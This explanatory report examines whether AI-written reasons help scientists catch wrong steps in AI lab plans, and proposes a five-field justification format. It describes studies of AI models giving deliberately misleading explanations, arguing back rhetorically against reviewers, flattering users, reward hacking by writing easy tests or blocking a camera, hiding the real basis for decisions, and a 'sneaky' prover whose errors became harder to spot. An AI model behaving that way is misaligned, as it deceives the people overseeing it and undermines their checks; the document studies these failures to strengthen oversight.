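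Three of the explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradicting explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions helped, but people still accepted most of the answers that the explanations themselves disproved. The team hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred only on particular questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap.

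### Misleading reasons and models that argue back

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied explanations meant to mislead. This is a worse case than an honest mistake, where the AI's explanation usually isn't designed to be especially convincing. The researchers asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. An AI then told them whether each statement was true, and they could change their rating. The AI was deliberately wrong about half the time, and it gave reasons to about half the people.

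People believed false headlines more, and true ones less, when the AI gave a reason for its wrong verdict. The deceptive reasons were more persuasive than the honest ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking didn't reliably protect people, but they found a reason less credible if it didn't logically support the verdict. This is encouraging, because a scientist can notice that a reason doesn't follow even if she doesn't know the facts. However, the researchers had selected the clearest reasons from several attempts, so an ordinary AI's mistakes may be less convincing.

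One of the study's examples seems to be wrong. The team treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so if participants saw the item in this form, the experiment would have counted some people who learned the truth as deceived. The trivia set had 28 statements, so one mistake is unlikely to account for the overall result, and it doesn't affect the results for the headlines.

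A scientist can challenge a language model's explanation, and the model can reply. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, studied such exchanges between Boston Consulting Group consultants and GPT-4 as they worked on a business problem. When the consultants tried to check GPT-4's analysis, it responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of data they hadn't asked for, according to *Validating LLM Output?* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Ferrazzi and Smith report in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* that GPT-4 argued harder the more the consultants pushed back.

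Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the study included 244 consultants, while Ferrazzi and Smith say 72, who may be a subset. Lifshitz told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but results from one model released in 2023 are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defended its analysis wasn't necessarily misleading anyone.

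Models can also be too agreeable. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study in which 11 models endorsed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Such a model might drop a sound step from its plan as soon as a scientist questioned it.

### Persuasive reasons and checkable reasons

A *persuasive* reason makes the reader more willing to accept a step. A *checkable* reason lets her compare the step with something other than the AI's word, such as a label, a published value or a sum she can do herself. A reason can be both, and one person may be able to check a reason that another can't.

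The experiments suggest that explanations make people accept more advice, right or wrong, unless finding a fault in the explanation takes much less effort than solving the problem. The highlighted route through a large maze made faults that easy to find, as did the links for the minority who opened them. The route in words could also be checked, but doing so took too much work. The contradictory paragraph about Brazil fits this pattern less well, because the sum was easy and most people still missed the mistake. They may not have thought to check the paragraph.

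The researchers easily got AI models to give reasons for wrong answers. Kim's team asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote paragraphs much like the ones it wrote when they simply asked the question. Danry's team had a model complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" for false statements. If an AI can justify a wrong step in an experimental plan as well as a right one, its explanation is no evidence that the step is right.

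This pattern comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways besides the kind of reason given. Only Vasconcelos's group deliberately varied how hard the reasons were to check, using mazes, where a path drawn through a wall is clearly wrong. Many of the reasons given for laboratory steps are harder to judge. A chemist can read that adding a reagent more slowly "should" reduce side products, agree that it generally does, and still not know whether it will in this reaction.

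### Whether experts read reasons differently

Most participants in the language-model experiments couldn't have checked the reasons from their own knowledge. In Steyvers's multiple-choice experiments, people answered about as accurately as the model because they mostly copied it. But if an AI justifies an amount to an experienced chemist by claiming that a salt barely dissolves in water, she may know at once that it dissolves easily. The explanation would then help her catch the error, while it would only persuade a layperson, so experiments on laypeople could underestimate how much reasons help scientists.

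Whether an AI's reasons help a scientist stop wrong steps in its plan depends on how many of those reasons she can check. In an invented example, she stops 40% of wrong steps when the AI gives no reasons. When it gives reasons, she stops 90% of the wrong steps whose reasons she checks, but only 20% of the others, because a plausible explanation reassures her. She then stops 55% of all wrong steps if she checks half of the reasons, but only 27% if she checks one in ten. With these figures, written reasons help her only if she checks more than about 29% of them.

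A chemist making a familiar compound could probably easily exceed that. But she needs an AI's plan most when the work is new to her, and then she can check fewer of its reasons. Even an expert would probably have accepted the false explanation about dyes in the hydrogen experiment.

Being able to do a task isn't always enough to catch wrong advice either. Bansal's participants could read the beer reviews on their screens, but when the AI was wrong, they still did worse with an explanation than without one. The highlighted phrase was usually a real part of the review, so people who checked that it was there would have learned nothing about the parts the AI hadn't highlighted.

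Research on clinicians gives only modest support to the idea that explanations help people catch wrong advice. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported an experiment in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with help from an AI. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, and these made the clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model restored little of the lost accuracy.

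The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. According to the review, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that led to its prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. These are averages, so the highlights could have helped the surgeons reject some wrong predictions while leading them to accept others. Coloured highlights are also a poor substitute for a written reason, which an expert could dispute.

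Experts may be unaware of how much an AI has influenced them. Requarth describes a study in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing asking prices that the researchers had altered. The prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on their professional judgement. This is indirect evidence, because an asking price isn't an explanation, but it is a reason not to rely on a scientist's own claim that an AI's explanations don't affect her.

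Requarth also argues that someone can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still end up thinking about the problem in the AI's terms. If a plan includes a long justification for the temperature, the scientist will probably think about the temperature. She may correctly conclude that it is fine and never ask why the experiment has no untreated sample for comparison.

Requarth writes that no one has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. He allows that scientists' training may make them less susceptible than the people in these studies. Experts probably catch more bad reasons in subjects they know well, but nobody knows how many more, or whether this makes up for the extra trust that a fluent reason creates.

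### Three justifications for melting the wax

A scientist is about to dry a wax sample, and her plan sets the oven to 70 °C. She remembers that wax like this melts at about 60 °C, and a colleague needs the sample's surface intact. As in the earlier example, an odd-looking step like this has a 14% chance of being wrong.

If the plan gives no reason, the chance stays at 14%, and she has only her own doubt to go on. She might ask someone, or assume the plan is right for a reason she doesn't know.

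Suppose the AI adds that "a higher drying temperature removes moisture more completely and makes later measurements more reproducible". This sounds competent and is often true, but the AI could have written it about 70 °C, 50 °C or 90 °C, and for almost any material. It would be just as likely to write this if the step were wrong, so the chance that the step is wrong is still 14%, yet she probably no longer feels a need to ask.

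A checkable justification could read "this wax melts at 82 °C, as the label on the bag shows, so it will stay solid at 70 °C". The scientist can check the label in ten seconds without knowing much about wax. If it gives 60 °C, the AI has probably confused two kinds of wax. If it gives 82 °C, she misremembered the melting point and can carry on. If the plan calls for melting the sample, the AI could instead write that step 9 pours the wax into a mould, which she can check by reading that step.

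Suppose, again with invented figures, that checks like these come out as the AI predicted for 95% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. If the label matches the plan, the chance that the step is wrong falls from 14% to about 2%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to about 75%. Some wrong steps would still pass, because the label can confirm the melting point but not whether the sample contains something else that spoils at 70 °C.

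None of this happens if she doesn't check the label on the bag. A precise temperature and a mention of the label might even reassure her more than the vague sentence did, just as some of Kim's participants found answers more credible because they came with links. The participants opened a link only 26% of the times they could. If the scientist checked that rarely and otherwise behaved as in the earlier calculation, she would stop about 38% of wrong steps, slightly fewer than if the AI had given no reasons.

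## What a required justification must contain to make checking work

A laboratory that only asks an AI to justify its plan may get sentences as vague as the one about drying temperatures. To get reasons that staff can check, the laboratory has to specify what the reasons must contain. This idea comes from AI safety research, where people look for ways to supervise systems whose work they can't judge by the results alone.

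### Supervising the process

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, contrasted two ways of supervising an AI. Developers can supervise outcomes, rewarding the system for good final results however it got them, or supervise the process, judging each step of its reasoning. Engineers came to trust the James Webb Space Telescope in the second way, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

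Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that some outcomes arrive too late to learn from, and that a system rewarded for outcomes may learn to produce results that only look good. Someone carrying out an experimental plan faces the first problem on a smaller scale, because they would see the result of a hazardous step only after the accident.

Checking a plan step by step assumes that someone can divide a long task into short steps that each make sense on their own. Protocols only partly meet this condition. A biologist could approve each of two primers in a cloning plan and miss that they don't work together. A justification therefore has to explain how the steps fit together as well as why each one is there.

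A comment on Ought's post suggested that people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome. That would have helped in the crystallization case, where the agent planned for yield and ignored purity. But a better description of the goal would not prevent a bottle from bursting during the experiment.

### Approving a step before seeing the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that relies on approval in advance. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers train an AI to choose actions that maximise its total reward over a whole task:

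reward now + expected rewards later

An early action can then pay off by making later cheating easier. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which poor programs could pass. MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer predicts how useful the action will be, without seeing what happens next. Writing easy tests no longer increases the model's later reward, so training stops favouring them. The model trained this way scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

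In a simpler experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, but it could obstruct a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms from the original team's data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

MONA requires steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and she has to judge them by predicting where they will lead. When Farquhar's group based approval on simulated outcomes instead, the cheating came back. Her predictions can be fairly rough, though, and the method can still work.

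The scientist also has to resist persuasion. An AI trained with MONA can still gain by making a bad step look good, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting it explain itself before approval can make this more likely. So if developers train an AI on scientists' reactions to its justifications, they may teach it to write persuasive ones. A laboratory that only uses justifications to filter plans avoids this but doesn't improve the AI.

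Heath also replaced the perfect approver with one that had learned from examples. In the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect approver. Training lasted about 1,500 steps instead of about a million, so the agent may not have had time to learn.

### Reasons that a weaker reader can check

The justification that the wax melts at 82 °C, as its label shows, is *legible* if the technician can understand it in the time she has. It is *verifiable* if she has the label to check it against. It is *faithful* if the melting point really is why the AI chose 70 °C. The vague sentence about drying was legible, but nobody could check it.

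Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. They use "legibility" for reasoning that is both clear and easy to check, so their results bear on the first two properties together. The team, at OpenAI, used school maths problems and repeated three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
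2. A larger model, the prover, learns to convince the verifier. In its "helpful" role it earns rewards for convincing solutions that are correct, and in its "sneaky" role for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones.

Ideally, the helpful prover ends up writing only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Real models only come close to this.

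The team then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the game, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and by the end they did about as well as with solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. The game therefore kept solutions legible as the model improved, but didn't make them clearer than they were at the start.

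The sneaky prover is more worrying because, in a pilot with ten people, its mistakes became harder to spot as training went on. The pilot was flawed, since people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have grown tired or more practised. It still suggests that training a model to be convincing can improve its explanations but also make its errors harder to detect.

Training for legibility also reduced accuracy. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the model trained in the game got about 60% of the problems right, while the one trained only for correctness got about 80%. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another, a "translator", rewrite the solution in a checkable form. With small models, the solver alone scored 57.0%, the solver with the translator 56.9%, and their version of the ordinary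 game 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, and 99.8% of the translations did. This standard is much weaker than requiring a translation to keep the solver's reasons. A laboratory could use the same arrangement, with one AI choosing the experiment and another explaining it. The explanation might be clear and checkable, but the second AI could make up reasons that had nothing to do with the choice.

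Better planners may be harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening parts of 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 larger models, and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39). The trend is not consistent, since the most accurate model ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness but one of the next most accurate ranked first. The readers were also models, and a chemist may have trouble with different gaps in the reasoning.

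### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Farquhar's group also ran an experiment with invented loan applications. An AI rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

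After ordinary training, the AI's decisions depended on nationality, but its text didn't mention it. The researchers showed this dependence by changing only the nationality in an application, which made the decisions much less accurate. After training with MONA, the same change made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the AI for mentioning nationality, but its text still left nationality out. So a model can omit its real reason even when training doesn't penalize stating it.

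In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models questions that contained hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better. But Roytburg and colleagues note that the leading commercial systems they considered provide only summaries of the model's reasoning, so a scientist may not see the reasoning itself.

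A laboratory can use the test from the loan experiment. The scientist tells the AI that the wax melts at 60 °C and asks for the plan again. If the temperature in the plan is still 70 °C, the melting point probably wasn't the reason for that temperature. If the temperature changes, the melting point was at least part of the reason.

Whether a justification gives the AI's actual reasons matters less when the AI has made an honest mistake. If the label gives the wax's melting point as 82 °C, a scientist can tell that the wax will stay solid at 70 °C without knowing why the AI chose that temperature. The actual reasons matter much more when a step serves a purpose that the plan doesn't state. Every reason the AI gives could then be true and easy to check, yet leave out the real purpose. The person running the step can't discover this omission from the justification alone, so someone who knows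 the whole project also needs to read it.

### A format with five fields

A laboratory could require the AI to fill in five fields. Nobody seems to have tested these fields together, so the errors listed here are the ones they should expose.

| Field | What the AI writes | Error it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question the experiment answers, and how the steps serve it | A step that has nothing to do with the question |
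| Departures | Each step that differs from standard practice, with a reason | A hazard or mistake that the AI didn't intend |
| Predicted result | A number and a range | Wrong amounts or units, or a gamble that looks like a safe bet |
| Result that would count against the plan | A result that would show the idea is wrong | A missing control or an unfair comparison |
| Source | A label, page or earlier step for each important fact | An invented or misread fact |

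The list of departures is useful partly because an odd step missing from it is more likely to be a mistake. An AI can declare an unusual step that it chose on purpose, but it usually can't declare a slip, because it doesn't recognise it as one. The odd-looking step discussed earlier had a 14% chance of being wrong. If the AI declares 80% of the odd steps that are right and 20% of those that are wrong, that chance falls to about 4% when the step is declared and rises to about 39% when it isn't, in which case the scientist should ask about it.

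Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI company LabOS, recommends a similar rule for AI systems that carry out protocols. In Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, he suggests instructing them that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." When a person carries out the protocol, the rule could apply to any departure that the AI hasn't declared.

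A numerical prediction helps the person running an experiment understand its purpose. If a chemist sees that her optimiser predicts a yield below her best so far, she knows the run is exploratory and is less likely to lose trust in the optimiser if the run fails. The laboratory can also compare predictions with results over time, which is a better way to judge the AI's reliability than relying on memory.

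The fourth field would have been hard to fill in for the cloning designs that lacked a control.

Here is the format filled in for a comparison of two plant feeds, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether feed B makes basil seedlings grow taller than feed A does in four weeks. Ten pots get each feed. |
| Departures | Half the dose on the labels, because seedlings need less. The pots change places every two days, because one end of the sill is sunnier. |
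| Predicted result | An average height of 15 cm with feed B and 12 cm with feed A. Plants on the same feed will vary by about 2 cm (the standard deviation). |
| Result that would count against the plan | Feed B's plants are on average less than 1.5 cm taller. |
| Source | The label on each bottle, which gives a full dose of 10 ml per litre. The plan uses 5 ml. |

The executor can check the dose against the label in a few seconds. If the label gives the full dose as 5 ml per litre, the plan doesn't halve it, and she has found a mistake without knowing anything about basil. A colleague who knows some statistics can check the 1.5 cm. With ten plants on each feed and this much variation, a feed that worked as predicted would fail the test about 5% of the time, and a feed no better than A would pass it about as often.

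If the AI had put feed B on the sunny sill and feed A in the shade without listing this as a departure, feed B's plants would probably grow taller even if both bottles contained the same liquid. Someone who reads the fourth field and asks how feed B could fail has a much better chance of noticing this than someone who only checks the dose against the label.

### Getting people to use it

People may read the AI's reasons less critically if they haven't first formed their own view. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, and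 the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

An executor could therefore cover the AI's numbers and write down what she expects for the two or three most important steps. This won't remove the AI's influence. The pathologists had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's estimate and still moved about halfway towards it, though the two-week gap may have weakened their commitment. If the work is so new that she has no expectation, she should write "don't know", so that her supervisor at least knows nobody has really checked that step.

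A second reader helps if she reads independently, which Skitka's pairs of students apparently didn't do. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each X-ray, and a 2008 review by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that double reading detected more cancers than single reading.

In a laboratory, the second reader should therefore read the plan before seeing the first reader's comments. The second reader could also be another AI, preferably not a copy of the one that wrote the plan. In the maths experiment, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

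*Planted errors* keep people looking when real errors are rare. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screeners whether they noticed. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback gave people a better threshold for reporting a target, and the improvement lasted for a while after targets became rare again. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues also recommend planting errors in AI systems, and cite studies in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards.

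In the earlier example, an executor with a d′ of 2 flagged 31% of wrong steps when 0.5% of steps were wrong. If the laboratory also plants harmless errors in 5% of the steps, and she minds missing those as much as missing real ones, she would flag 77% of wrong steps at the best threshold. But she would also flag 10% of the right steps, up from 0.6%, so a laboratory might prefer to plant fewer errors. Somebody has to remove every planted error before the plan reaches the bench and promptly tell her which ones she missed.

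Warnings are easier to provide, but they may only make people appear to check more. Kupfer's team asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick the best five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI's ratings, then repeat the task for another job. Three ratings in each set were wrong, in one case because the software failed to recognise an applicant's academic title. In the first task, people who had read a warning about possible errors opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 for people who hadn't.

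The warned group didn't choose significantly better. They made 4.39 correct choices out of five compared with 4.10 in the first task, and 4.39 compared with 4.46 in the second. The task was easy, which left little room to improve. But the warned group rated their decisions more highly, so the extra clicking may have given them unjustified confidence. Telling people they were legally responsible for the decision had no significant effect on their checking, in line with the mixed results for accountability. Skitka's students did better after learning about the two kinds of error, so a warning may work better if it describes how the particular AI tends to go wrong.

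None of this helps if the executor finds an error but feels unable to stop. She needs a rule that lets her pause any step without proving it wrong, and the delay should count against the project rather than her own schedule. The evidence for such a rule is indirect. In 1996, Amy Edmondson reported that hospital units with better-rated managers and teamwork recorded more drug errors, apparently because nurses there felt freer to report them. Nobody seems to have tested a right to stop with people carrying out AI-generated plans. Cong thinks an AI is unlikely to cause physical harm on its own because it would need a human accomplice, but an executor who can't safely refuse could unintentionally become that accomplice.

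### What the requirement would cost

The AI fills in the fields, but scientists have to spend time reading them. The format could still save time if it makes checking easier. In the earlier example, a 30-minute check that caught 40% of errors was worthwhile only if more than about 3% of plans were wrong. If the fields cut the check to 10 minutes and raised the catch rate to 60% (both invented figures), it would be worthwhile if more than about 0.7% of plans were wrong.

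Routine plans don't need a full justification. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for costly, risky or irreversible ones. A technician making her usual salt solution might see only the list of departures, while a plan that uses the only sample of a rare material would need all five fields and a second reader. Someone other than the AI should decide which plans are routine.

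The justification could also grow so long that nobody reads it, as GPT-5's notebook in the Ginkgo project shows. A one-page limit would help, but a short text can leave out what the reader needs. In Roytburg's comparison, the model with the shortest reasoning averaged 686 tokens (pieces of words) and ranked seventh for helpfulness, while the one with the longest averaged 5,716 and ranked second. A sensible compromise is a one-page justification, with the full calculation behind each number available to anyone who doubts it.

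Box-ticking is harder to prevent. An AI can write "none" under departures every time, and a technician can sign without reading. Asking her to copy down the value on the label is better than asking her to tick "source checked", because she has to find the label to do it, but it still doesn't show that she thought about the value. The best test is to plant errors in the plans. If staff miss most of them, the form isn't working. The laboratory can also test the AI by counting the departures that people find but the AI didn't declare.

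Even an honest reader can check only what is on the form. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which alternatives and evidence people see can shape a decision without the authority to make it. An AI that fills in all five fields has a good deal of this influence, so the reader also needs the complete plan and permission to ask about things that aren't on the form.

The most serious drawback of requiring a justification may be losing good ideas that nobody can justify in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have seen its value. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes they consider limited enough for developers to handle by monitoring.

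A laboratory can lose fewer of these ideas by loosening its standard of approval. A scientist who approves only what she would have done herself will reject almost everything new. Farquhar's group prefers to require only that the overseer see why a step could help, even if she couldn't plan the rest of the work. By that standard, the overseer might have approved the rough handling of the bacteria in the cloning project if the AI had explained why concentrating them could help.

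Some good steps will fail even the looser standard. The laboratory can run the safe, cheap ones on a small scale without a convincing reason, and refuse only those that could hurt someone or destroy something it can't replace. The form can also protect unusual ideas. In the cloning project, a cautious scientist who read under departures that GPT-5's two proteins had to go in together would have known not to test them one at a time.
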